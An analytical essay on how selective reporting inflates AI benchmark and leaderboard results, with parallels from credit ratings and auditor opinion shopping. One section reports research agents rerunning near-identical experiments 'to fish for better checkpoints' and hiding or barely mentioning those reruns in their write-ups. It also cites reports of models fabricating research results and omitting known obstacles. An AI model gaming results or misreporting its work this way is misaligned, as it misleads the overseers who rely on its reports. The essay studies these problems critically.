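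News outlets then repeated the headline figure without describing the setup behind it. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it, like many others, had compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But the 7.8% came from the standard setup. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Sol reached 38.3% in OpenAI's own test with preserved reasoning and condensed histories. Astra therefore improved on Sol by about 55 points on the standard setup and about 62 with the extra features, not by the 92 points that comparing 99.9% with 7.8% suggests.

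The choice of setup can also change which model comes first. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 100% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, without stating the setup for either. Fable led on the standard setup, with 79% (reported in Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*) to Astra's 70.3%.

People disagree about which setup is fairer. ARC Prize chose a generic setup to expose weaknesses and treat all models alike. In *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, OpenAI points out that commercial developers adapt harnesses to each model. François Chollet, co-founder of ARC Prize, rejects harnesses built for the benchmark but accepts general settings that every customer can use, as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

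An earlier experiment supports his distinction. With a harness built by hand for one game environment, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% in that environment and 0% in an unfamiliar one. For someone who will use Astra through OpenAI's interface, the adapted score is probably the better guide, since the features that produced it don't depend on the game.

### Checking published scores

The examples above don't show how often developers inflate their scores. Epoch AI looked for inflation by comparing published GPQA Diamond scores with those from its own runs, for one model from each of eight developers.

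| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overstatement seems to be rare. This is good evidence against large overstatements, such as presenting a majority vote as a single answer when the vote adds many points. The comparison could also have revealed a published score that came from a much stronger private version of the model.

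Comparing published scores with Epoch AI's could easily miss smaller effects. With these standard errors, the two scores would have to differ by 4 to 6 points for the difference to be statistically significant. If a developer gained 3 points by keeping the best of ten runs, the comparison would usually not detect it.

The standard errors also look too large for this comparison. They are about the size you would expect if the 198 questions were a random sample from a larger pool. But Epoch AI and the developers used the same questions, so an unusually easy or hard set would affect both scores alike. Comparing the results question by question could detect smaller differences.

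Of the seven scores that developers reported themselves, six were higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference over all seven was 1.1 points. This leaves out Mistral's score, which came from an outside evaluator whose result the company endorsed. The pattern is slight, since at least six of seven would be higher one time in sixteen if each score were equally likely to be higher or lower. Keeping the better of two runs with a standard deviation of 2 points would produce a gap of this size, but so might better prompts or fewer technical errors.

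Rerunning GPQA cannot reveal that a developer left out another benchmark on which its model did badly, or that the model was trained on the questions, which would raise both the developer's score and the rerun score. GPQA also needs little more than a prompt and four possible answers, so it gives developers fewer choices to exploit than a test of coding agents does. The comparison covers no models from 2026.

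### Research agents that choose what to report

AI agents that run their own experiments can also select among the results. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test by Epoch AI in which agents had to invent a method for training language models. Epoch AI compared their methods with one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 GPU-hours.

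When Fable 5 and Sol made little progress, both repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave random variation more chances to produce a high score. Their transcripts show they recognized that this would falsely raise their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). In its write-up, it mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the measures, while Sol didn't mention its own.

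On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. Owen and Bye reduced this to 15% after excluding the part that fell outside the task and allowing for slower training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Owen and Bye leave open whether the agents were cheating, confused or incoherent, but in any case a reader who saw only the write-ups would have been misled.

This test covers two models and one task, so it can't show how common the behavior is. OpenAI's documents give some reason to expect more of it. In its safety report on GPT-5.6, quoted in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026), the company acknowledges cases of "fabricating research results". According to the report on the GPT-6.2 models, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, these models are more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their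 work. Leaving out obstacles and hiding failed runs are different behaviors, but both make a result look more solid than it is.

Selection can also happen when every agent reports honestly. Suppose a hundred agents each test one worthless idea and a researcher reads only the most promising report. The result in that report is the best of a hundred draws, about 2.5 standard deviations above the truth. At the usual 5% significance level, about five of the hundred ideas will appear to work.

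One advantage agents have over human researchers is that software can record every run they start. Epoch AI's reviewers found the repeated runs by checking the agents' work and transcripts, and couldn't have found them from Sol's write-up alone. Another safeguard is to repeat the winning experiment many times. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, which covers agents' attempts to train an image classifier as quickly as possible, scores each solution by running it 200 times. The average of 200 runs has about 14 times less random variation than a single run. If the runs are new, averaging them also removes the advantage of a solution that an agent kept because of one lucky result.

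## Choosing which model variant to publish on a leaderboard

A developer that runs a benchmark itself can repeat the test and keep the best result. On a public leaderboard, someone else runs the test and publishes the scores, so the developer loses much of its choice over which result to report. But if the leaderboard lets the developer test unreleased versions of its model, the developer can try many and release the one that scores best. The best-known dispute over this practice concerns Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by visitors' votes. It began as a university project in 2023, was later renamed LMArena and is now called Arena.

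### From votes to ratings

A visitor to the site types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The site calls each comparison a battle. The share of battles a model wins would be a poor rating, because it depends on which opponents the model happened to face. The site uses the Bradley–Terry model instead. It gives each language model a strength β, and the chance that model i beats model j is

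1 / (1 + e^(βj − βi))

A program then finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. *SciArena* (2025), which describes a similar platform for scientific questions, notes that the order of the battles doesn't affect the result, whereas it can affect the Elo ratings used in chess. It enters every vote twice so that a tie can count as one win for each side.

Chatbot Arena multiplies the strengths by about 174 and adds 1,000. On this scale, a model rated 100 points above another should win 64% of their battles. If model A is 100 points above B, and B is 100 points above C, A should beat C 76% of the time, even if the Arena has never paired A with C.

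Luck can change a rating substantially when a model has few votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a critical study of the leaderboard, calculates that a rating based on n votes against equally strong opponents has a standard error of about 347/√n points, which is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000.

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the battles behind a rating are a fair sample of the rated model's performance. Suppose a developer privately tests ten identical variants, with 3,000 votes each, and releases the one with the highest rating. That variant's votes contain more lucky wins than a fair sample would, so if the leaderboard uses them, the published rating is about 10 points too high on average. The Bradley–Terry regression can't correct for this because the votes don't show that the variant was chosen from ten.

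Confidence intervals don't solve the problem either. Arena now uses the intervals around all the ratings to show the range of ranks each model could have. This shows ordinary noise well, but the interval around a selected rating is centered too high. With 27 identical variants, the winner's 95% interval would lie entirely above its true rating almost half the time.

### Counting the private variants

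Singh and colleagues combined several sources covering about 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 providers. The site removes private battles from the data it releases, so they also collected 5,864 battles directly from the site between January and March 2025, prompting the anonymous models to identify themselves. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta in the period before it released Llama 4. Another 16 Meta variants appeared only on the leaderboard for questions about images, bringing Meta's total to 43. They also attributed 10 private variants to Google and 7 to Amazon, and found none from academic labs.

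These counts are approximate, since a model's answer about who made it can be wrong. Some of LMArena's own experimental routers answered that they were ChatGPT, and Singh and colleagues identified a few of the Meta variants from only one or two answers. The counts may also miss some variants, because the answers from 14 other private models never identified their makers. Singh and colleagues also couldn't see the private variants' final ratings, so they don't know how much Meta gained by choosing among them. The count also doesn't show that all 27 were candidates for the same release.

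Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They say they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few battles.

### Fifty points or a hundred

To estimate the possible gain from testing several variants, Singh and colleagues simulated variants whose true ratings were normally distributed around 1,200. In their summary of findings, they cite a plot of the results as showing a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, but in an appendix they describe the same plot as showing a gain of 50 points from testing 20.

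These figures can't both come from one simulation, because testing more variants can't lower the expected maximum. A gain of 100 points from 10 variants requires their true ratings to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, and a gain of 50 from 20 requires about 27. Each figure holds only for the spread it assumes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* didn't measure how much real variants differ, and the abstract of its NeurIPS conference version gives neither figure.

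The simulation as described contains no voting noise, so the variant with the highest score is the best one. The whole gain, whether 50 points or 100, is a real difference in how much voters like the models. The paper's theorem about selection has the same limitation, because it proves that the highest of several ratings is on average higher than a typical one, which is true even if every rating is exact.

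The appendix also calculates the effect of noise separately, giving an overstatement of 17.7 points for 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each. This calculation approximates the expected maximum with √(2 log N). Using the exact expected maximum gives 14 points.

Singh and colleagues also ran two tests on the live site. In the first, they submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, without telling the operators that they were the same. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. In the second, two different candidate versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

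### The operators' reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the study left out the confidence intervals. They were ±27 points for the higher-scoring copy and about ±20 for the other, so they overlap. If these are 95% intervals, identical copies would differ by 17 points or more about one time in three.

The overlap confirms that the gap could easily be luck, but a developer can still publish the higher score. The gain is less than 17 points because luck affects the lower score too. With intervals this wide, publishing the better score of two identical copies adds about 7 points on average. The two different candidates were 38 points apart. If their intervals were similar, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time, so the candidates probably did differ. However, Singh and colleagues call these two scores the "extreme ends", so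 they may have picked the pair for the size of its gap.

LMArena also denies favoring large companies. It says that any provider may submit as many variants as the site has room for, and that large labs submit more because they develop more models. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI.

Leaderboard results aren't comparable if some companies test more variants than others and publish only their best, even if the same rules apply to every company. Suppose one company tests 27 variants and another tests one, and all 28 are equally good and get the same number of votes. Each variant is equally likely to get the highest rating, so the first company has a 27 in 28 chance of ranking above the second.

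It is also unclear whether every provider knew that it could test multiple variants. The reply cites a policy, public since March 2024, in which LMSYS, the group that then ran the site, promised to make the evaluation process public. But the reply says that a future version will "explicitly state" that everyone may test multiple variants, so a small lab could have read the earlier policy without realizing this.

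According to LMArena's own analysis, selection adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and this error falls to zero as new votes arrive. That is close to the 14 points calculated above, so the two sides disagree less about noise than it appears from their headline numbers. If the site gives old and new votes equal weight, 3,000 new votes halve the error, but it takes 27,000 to cut it to a tenth, and by then most of the publicity around a launch is probably over.

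### Luck, real differences and voters' tastes

LMArena's strongest argument is that a developer that tests several candidates and releases the one people prefer gives its users a better model, at least by the voters' standard. The table shows how much of the gain is real when a developer tests 27 variants with 3,000 votes each. All figures are in rating points, and gains are relative to the average variant.

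| Standard deviation of true ratings | Gain in published rating | Gain in true rating | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.7 | 0 | 12.7 |
| 10 | 23.7 | 16.9 | 6.8 |
| 20 | 41.9 | 38.1 | 3.8 |

As in Smith and Winkler's examples, the overstatement shrinks as the real differences grow, so a very large gain from private testing would be mostly real. Singh and colleagues call the whole gain a bias and point out that part of it remains no matter how many votes come in. But that part is the real difference between the chosen variant and the average one, and the published rating would describe the chosen variant correctly.

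The same reasoning applies to another of their simulations, in which a company whose models are weaker on average overtakes a rival by submitting its best variant. If that variant really is better than the one model the rival submitted, it deserves the higher rank. The rival may still have a legitimate complaint if it didn't know it could test several variants too.

However, a true rating on this site measures only how often its voters prefer a model's answers. Willison (2025) notes in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that bulleted lists and answers of a particular length tend to do better, though some users may not want them. Suppose that in the last row of the table, half the variance in true ratings comes from formatting that a particular customer doesn't care about. About 19 of the 38 points are then worthless to her. Unlike the part of the gain that comes from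 luck, this part doesn't shrink with more votes, because they only measure the voters' tastes more precisely.

The share due to taste could be large when a developer chooses among final candidates. Singh and colleagues describe such candidates as similar in overall performance but good at different tasks because of differences in the last stages of training. If the candidates differ little in ability, style may well decide which one wins.

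Private testing also sends voters' prompts to the developer's servers, which can help the developer train for voters' tastes. In the data Cohere received, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. To see how much such data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small Cohere model with different amounts of it.

| Share of training data from Chatbot Arena | Win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
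|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts taken from the site, with a language model as the judge. LMArena objects that no people voted in this experiment, so it can't show how much a model would gain on the real leaderboard. Singh and colleagues anticipate this objection, noting that ArenaHard results correlate closely with the site's rankings. But a correlation across ordinary models may not hold for a model trained on prompts from the same source.

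MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, doesn't show whether the gain came from matching voters' tastes. Training on chat prompts could make a model more useful in conversation without improving its answers to multiple-choice questions. The experiment does show that training on data from the site can greatly improve results on similar prompts without improving everything else.

### Llama 4 Maverick

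Meta's Llama 4 release in April 2025 combined several of these problems. According to the NeurIPS abstract, an unnamed provider tested 27 private variants before publishing one, which ranked second on the leaderboard. Meta's score there came from "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", which wasn't the Maverick model that people could download.

In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the site's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was customized "to optimize for human preference". They also said that Meta's interpretation of their policy didn't match what they expected from providers. They released more than 2,000 of the battles for public review, promised to add the downloadable version to the site, and said they were updating their policies.

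This was a different failure from picking a lucky variant. The experimental model's rating may have been accurate, but the public received a different model. More votes on the experimental model wouldn't have fixed this. Someone had to test the released model separately or check that the two were the same.

When *The Leaderboard Illusion* appeared later that month, the operators replied that they publish a score only for the model a provider releases. The answer disappointed Willison. If the site enforces this rule, a company can't attach one model's score to another, but it can still test dozens of variants and release the top scorer. Willison wanted a footnote beside each leading model giving the number of variants its developer had tested and the other variants' scores.

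### What the rules still allow

LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, from mid-2025, first made it explicit that all providers may test multiple variants before release. It also commits the site to publishing all votes used for the public leaderboard from July 2025. For unlisted models, it says only that the site may release data under the label "anonymous", so outsiders still couldn't tell whose variants they were.

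LMArena's September 2025 policy added a label that marks a model's score as preliminary if the provider tested the model anonymously before releasing it. The label stays until enough new votes come in (LMArena, 2025). LMArena had originally proposed the label only for cases where more than ten models were in testing at once, and had set the requirement at 2,000 new votes. The September policy applies the label regardless of how many models were in testing, but no longer specifies how many votes are needed.

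Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (April 30, 2026) addresses the kind of substitution that occurred with Maverick. It lets a provider publish a preliminary score up to two weeks before the model's general release, if people can already use the model on the site. The provider must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can retest the model.

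Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, an undated later version, restricts the leaderboard to developers' own models that are available worldwide but leaves the rules on private variants essentially unchanged.

| | September 2025 | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Testing several unreleased variants | Allowed | Allowed |
| Limit on their number | The site's capacity | The site's capacity |
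| Withdrawing an unreleased variant during its test | Allowed | Allowed |
| Stopping the test of a public model | Not mentioned | Not allowed |
| Disclosing how many variants were tested | Not required | Not required |
| Confirming that the tested and released models are identical | Not required | Required for early release |

A developer can therefore still test many variants, drop those doing badly, and release the one with the best private result. The policies require at least 1,000 votes per model. If 27 identical variants each got only that many, the winner's score would start about 22 points too high, though it would be labeled preliminary.

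The label would protect readers better if the site discarded the votes from the private test once it had enough new ones, but the policies don't specify whether it does. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* shows that the site can exclude older votes. In July 2026, Arena recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from that month on, without giving a reason.

Arena also corrects the ratings for some biases it can detect in the battles. In May 2026 it added a regression term for voters' tendency to prefer the answer on the left in battles that start inside an existing chat. Another term covers the advantage a model has when a model from the same company wrote the earlier part of the chat. Neither correction depends on how many variants a developer has tested.

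Singh and colleagues had asked for a strict limit on how many variants each provider can test at a time, suggesting three, and for permanent publication of every tested variant's score. The policies adopt neither proposal. Publishing the scores seems more useful than limiting the variants, because developers could keep searching for a better model while readers could see how many variants the winner outscored and by how much.

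## Choosing the evaluator

On a leaderboard such as Arena, all models face the same voters, and a developer gains by choosing which variant to publish. A developer can also keep the model fixed and choose who judges it. For decades, companies in other industries have usually picked and paid the agencies that rate their debt and the auditors that check their accounts. Economists and accounting researchers have studied what happens when these companies can get several judgements and show only one.

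### Honest agencies, inflated ratings

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. The issuer of a bond normally pays for its rating. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) shows that published ratings can be too high even if every agency is honest. In their model, each agency makes an unbiased but noisy estimate of an asset's quality. The issuer sees several of these estimates and publishes the most favorable, and investors don't account for this selection.

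The inflation grows with the disagreement among agencies, just as the inflation from reporting the best of several benchmark runs grows with the spread of their results. Agencies tend to agree about a simple bond, so its issuer has little to gain from shopping around. They disagree more about a complex asset, such as a bundle of thousands of mortgages. A shift toward complex assets can therefore raise published ratings even if no agency lowers its standards. More agencies also increase the inflation.

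### Agencies that compete for fees

An agency that earns money only from ratings the issuer likes also has a reason to be dishonest. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, add this to the problem. In their model, half of all investments are good and never default, and the rest default with probability p. A sale goes as follows:

1. The agency announces its fee.
2. It privately gets a signal of whether the investment is good or bad, which is right with probability e, and proposes a rating.
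3. The issuer sees the proposed rating and either buys and publishes it or pays nothing.
4. The issuer sets a price, and investors decide how much to buy.

Issuers never buy a bad rating, so the agency earns its fee only by proposing a good one. Investors punish it if it knowingly overrated an investment that then defaults. After a bad signal, a default has probability e × p. If losing investors' trust would cost the agency ρ in future profits, it inflates the rating whenever

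fee > e p ρ

Suppose the signal is right 90% of the time, bad investments default 20% of the time, and the agency would lose $10 million if investors caught it inflating a rating. An inflated rating then costs the agency $1.8 million on average, so it will inflate for any larger fee. The fee it can charge depends on how many investors take ratings at face value. Bolton and colleagues therefore expect more inflation in a boom, when more investors do so and defaults are less likely to expose the agency.

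Adding a second rating agency can make things worse even if both are honest. If each agency's signal is right 90% of the time, a bad investment gets a good rating from one agency 10% of the time, but from at least one of two agencies 19% of the time. The issuer publishes the good rating and drops the other. Sophisticated investors can infer the missing rating, but the issuer may set a price so high that only trusting investors buy. The trusting investors then buy too much, and the sophisticated ones stay out even when they would have bought at a lower price. Under the model's assumptions, which include a fairly large share of trusting investors, two honest agencies always produce a lower total gain than one.

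Two honest agencies are still better than one that inflates its ratings, but in the model, competition makes agencies honest only when relatively few investors are trusting. Bolton and colleagues also find that requiring every issuer to buy ratings from both agencies would work better than either arrangement. The agencies would have no reason to inflate their ratings, since their fees wouldn't depend on them, and investors would see both opinions.

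Ratings shopping happened in practice. Bolton and colleagues quote Brian Clarkson, then president of the rating agency Moody's, who acknowledged in 2008 that there was a lot of it and that the market didn't know which agencies had looked at a deal without being hired. They also cite Becker and Milbourn, who found that the quality of corporate bond ratings fell as a third agency, Fitch, became a stronger competitor. This fits the theory, but the same thing would happen if agencies lowered their standards to keep clients.

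In 2008 the three main agencies agreed with New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, that issuers would pay before the agency did its initial analysis. In the model, this removes the agency's reason to inflate ratings, but issuers can still hide a bad one. Disclosing every rating an issuer has paid for would prevent that, though issuers could still ask agencies informally what rating to expect. An agency paid up front also gets the same fee however careful its work is, so it may do careless work. Bolton and colleagues therefore want a regulator to enforce minimum standards.

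### Companies that change auditors

An auditor checks a company's accounts and publishes an opinion on them. Managers who expect an unfavorable opinion, such as a warning that the company could go out of business (a going-concern opinion), can dismiss the auditor and hire another. This practice is called opinion shopping.

To test whether a company gains by changing auditors, the opinion it got should be compared with the one the other auditor would have given in the same year. American studies that instead compared the old auditor's last opinion with the new auditor's first found no general improvement and concluded that opinion shopping was futile. That comparison can hide a real benefit. Suppose a company in decline got a clean opinion last year, and this year its old auditor would issue a warning with 60% probability and a new one with 40%. Changing auditors cuts the risk of a warning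 by a third, but the company's opinion will probably look the same as last year's or worse.

Lennox (2000) developed a way to estimate this and applied it to British companies. *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees* (Lennox, 2002) repeated the analysis with American data from 1996 to 1998, covering 828 dismissals and 18,445 cases in which a company kept its auditor. The method uses a statistical model to predict unfavorable opinions from a company's finances, its previous opinion and whether its auditor is new. It then estimates each company's probability of an unfavorable opinion if it keeps its auditor and if it changes, and tests whether companies tend to make the choice with the lower probability.

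They did in both countries. In 142 of the 828 American dismissals, or 17%, the predicted risk of an unfavorable opinion was lower with the new auditor, by an average of 18 percentage points. Lennox attributes these dismissals to opinion shopping. In the others, the change raised the risk by 1.7 points. Combining the two groups hides most of the benefit, which helps explain why the earlier studies missed it.

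A company that changed auditors to save money would still be among the 142 if its new auditor happened to be more lenient, so the 17% doesn't measure how many companies changed auditors to get leniency. The method also assumes that companies that kept their auditors and companies that changed them differ only in ways the model includes. If managers who dismissed an auditor knew that their company was recovering, the new auditor could look lenient just because it recognized the recovery.

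Two other findings support Lennox's interpretation. The dismissals attributed to shopping came later, an average of 49 days before the end of the financial year compared with 105 for the others, so managers would have had a better idea of what the old auditor was going to write. Audit committees, the groups of directors who oversee the audit, approved 38% of these dismissals and 65% of the others.

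Later studies used the same method. *Opinion-shopping* (Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues, 2022) found that companies in Spain got better opinions by changing audit firms, but not by changing the partner in charge within a firm. *Opinion Shopping to Avoid a Going Concern Audit Opinion* found that, among financially distressed companies that later got into trouble, auditors more often failed to warn about those that had shopped. This was clearest for companies that changed auditors. Those that shopped by keeping a lenient auditor didn't show the same rise in errors.

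Opinion shopping can also correct an auditor's mistake. *Opinion Shopping through Same-Firm Audit Office Switches* (2019) studied American companies that moved between offices of the same audit firm. Successful shopping was more common among companies with a low risk of bankruptcy, and these companies tended to choose offices that gave few false warnings. They also later reported higher-quality earnings than companies that shopped unsuccessfully. Some of them had probably left an auditor who was too harsh.

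### Treating silence as bad news

In theory, readers can protect themselves by treating a company's silence as proof of a bad result. Suppose an evaluator gives every company one mark out of ten, which the company can't fake but can choose whether to publish. A company with a ten will publish. Readers then know that no silent company has a ten, so companies with a nine gain by publishing too. The same reasoning applies to each lower mark, until only companies with the lowest mark have nothing to gain from publishing.

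The argument also applies when a company gets several judgements. If readers know that the company asked five evaluators but shows only two verdicts, they can assume that the other three were worse. If it shows only the best of five scores, and the scores have normally distributed errors, readers can subtract 1.16 standard deviations of the error to remove the expected inflation.

By contrast, the trusting investors in Bolton and colleagues' model still believe, when they see no rating, that the investment has an even chance of being good. But even perfectly rational readers can't treat silence as proof of a bad result if some companies have nothing to publish. Suppose half of 100 AI models are safe, and outside evaluators correctly test 50, of which 25 pass and 25 fail. The developers of the 25 that pass publish their results. Of the other 75 models, 25 are safe but untested, so readers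 should give a silent developer's model a one in three chance of being safe. A developer whose model failed does better by staying silent, since publishing the result would reduce that chance to zero. Developers of safe but untested models lose out, because readers trust their models less than they should.

Readers also need to know roughly how many judgements a company has sought. Henry (2009), in *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results*, studies a researcher who wants to persuade a reader and can leave out results but can't falsify them. When the reader can't see how much research she has done, she does more than she otherwise would and then discloses everything. If the reader expects ten results and she shows eight, he will assume two were bad. She therefore has to produce all ten to prove she is hiding nothing, even if eight would have been enough for a reader who could watch her work.

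Henry finds that forcing researchers to disclose everything can sometimes make matters worse, because the extra research can benefit society. He also finds situations where the researcher does withhold evidence, which strengthens the case for mandatory disclosure. The reassuring result depends on the reader working out how much research to expect, which is difficult for an outsider who doesn't know whether another test would cost the company $100 or $100,000.

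### Persuading a reader who can't see the failures

Favorable results can still be informative when failures are hidden. *Strategic Private Experimentation* (Felgenhauer and Schulte, 2014) models someone who runs tests one after another in private and can hide the bad results. She can still persuade a decision maker by showing enough good ones, provided the tests are accurate enough.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose the developer already knows whether its AI model is safe, a safe model passes a test 80% of the time and an unsafe one 20%, and a customer's approval is worth ten times the cost of a test. If the customer demands three passes, a developer with a safe model needs 3.75 tests on average. A developer with an unsafe model would need 15, which would cost more than approval is worth, so it won't try. The customer can therefore rely on three passes without knowing how many failures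 the developer has hidden.

With a less accurate test, which safe models pass 55% of the time and unsafe ones 45%, the customer has to demand five passes. A developer with a safe model then needs nine tests on average, which uses up nearly all the value of approval. The customer also has to demand more passes when the stakes are higher, and needs more than 20 if approval is worth a hundred of the more accurate tests. A press release that gives one score can't meet these requirements. An unsafe model needs only five attempts on average to pass the more accurate test once, so a single pass on a cheap test, such as a verdict from an AI judge, proves little.

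In *Bayesian persuasion with private experimentation*, Felgenhauer and Loerke (2017) let the persuader design the tests as well. They find that when she tests in private rather than in public, she succeeds less often but the decision maker gets better information.

Suppose 40% of models are safe, and a customer accepts a model if it is at least two-thirds likely to be safe. If testing is public, a developer can choose a lenient test that every safe model and a third of unsafe ones pass. The customer then accepts 60% of models, and two-thirds of those are safe. If testing is private, the developer could repeat this test until the model passed, so the customer would ignore the result. The developer therefore has to choose a test so strict that repeating it after a failure isn't worth the cost. If approval is worth as much as 20 tests cost, at most 5% of unsafe models can pass. The customer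 then accepts 43% of models, and 93% of those are safe. The more approval is worth, the stricter the test has to be. This assumes the customer can see how strict the test is, even when she can't see how often the developer ran it.

### When the best result is more informative than a random one

*Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares the highest results from a larger sample with the same number of random results. The selected results can be more or less informative than the random ones, depending on how the errors are distributed. The table gives the typical error in a reader's estimate of true quality after she subtracts the expected inflation. The standard deviation of a single result is 1. Exponential noise includes occasional large errors in the company's favor.

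| What the reader gets | Normal noise | Exponential noise |
|---|---|---|
| One random result | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Best of ten, and she knows it | 0.59 | 1.24 |
| One result or the best of ten, with equal chances, and she doesn't know which | 1.12 | 1.48 |
| Average of all ten | 0.32 | 0.32 |

With normal noise, the best of ten results varies less than a single result, so a reader who knows there were ten learns more from the best than from one chosen at random. With exponential noise she learns less, because the highest result is often a large error. In both cases, if she doesn't know whether the company selected the result, her estimate is worse than one based on a random result. The average of all ten gives a far better estimate than any single result, so the reader still does best to see them all.

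### Who chooses the evaluators of frontier AI models

Developers of frontier models, the most capable AI systems, produce most of their published benchmark results themselves. For some safety tests, they work with outside organizations such as METR and Apollo Research, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Outsiders need the developer's cooperation to test a model before its release, so the developer can influence who evaluates it even without paying them. METR has said that AI companies do not pay it for its evaluations, but it depends on them for early access.

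Developers can also influence what outside evaluators publish. In its 2025 report on GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text, and noted that this wasn't true of its other published reports. This requirement gave OpenAI an opportunity to remove anything unfavorable, though it doesn't show that the company did so.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI law, goes furthest in requiring outside evaluation. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to use qualified independent evaluators for models that could pose large-scale risks. They are exempt if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search and can't find a qualified evaluator. The developer picks the evaluator, explains the choice to the EU's AI Office and gives the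 office any available evaluator reports, which the public may not see.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that Appendix 3 of that chapter also requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible. These requirements guard against sloppy work, but a developer could still pick the most favorable of three valid and reproducible evaluations. The Network's advice to record every setting tried covers only the choices of one evaluator, who may not know which other evaluators the developer has approached.

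American rules are less strict. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish the extent to which outside evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risks, but doesn't require them to use any. Under the certification proposals that AI Frontiers criticizes, developers would typically choose and pay their certifiers, much as bond issuers choose and pay rating agencies.

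AI evaluators may also depend on a few large clients, because only a handful of companies develop frontier models. Losing one could badly hurt an evaluator that relies on them for fees or access. Bolton and colleagues' model of credit rating agencies predicts that an agency will inflate ratings more for its most important customers, and they cite a sample of subprime mortgage securities in which 12 firms arranged 80% of the deals. Paying an evaluator before the test wouldn't remove this pressure if the evaluator hopes for another contract.

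Adding evaluators can make the public safer or less safe, depending on who controls publication. Suppose each evaluator has a 70% chance of finding a dangerous capability that a model has, and their mistakes are independent. If three evaluators test the model and all must publish, the chance that at least one reports the danger is 97%. If the developer can instead choose one of the three reports to publish, the chance that at least one misses the danger is 66%, compared with 30% with a single evaluator.

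There seems to be no publicly documented case of a frontier developer getting several outside safety evaluations of the same model and publishing only the most favorable. The documented cases of selection in AI involve benchmarks and private leaderboard variants. The arrangements described here therefore give developers an opportunity to select among outside evaluations, but they are not evidence that developers do so.

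The lack of known cases isn't very reassuring either, because an unpublished evaluation may leave no public trace. Lennox could test for opinion shopping because American companies have to report every change of auditor, and those that keep their auditors publish opinions too. Outside evaluations of AI models have no comparable record, so nobody can yet run the same test on AI developers.

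## Correcting a reported result for selection

A reader who sees only the best of several scores can sometimes work out how much of that score is due to luck. New test data helps most, because then she doesn't need to know how many candidates there were. Without new data, she needs the other candidates' scores, or at least their number and spread.

### Testing the winner again

Suppose a developer tries forty prompts on a benchmark, keeps the one with the highest score, and tests it once more on new questions. Luck probably inflated the winning prompt's first score. The new questions played no part in the choice, so the errors in the second score average zero and that score is unbiased. This holds however many prompts the developer tried, even if it doesn't disclose the number.

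The developer has to publish the new score however it turns out. If it retests its top five prompts and again publishes only the best score, that score will tend to be too high as well. The retest also has to use new questions, because rerunning the old ones removes the luck in how the model sampled its answers but not the luck of questions that happened to suit the winning prompt.

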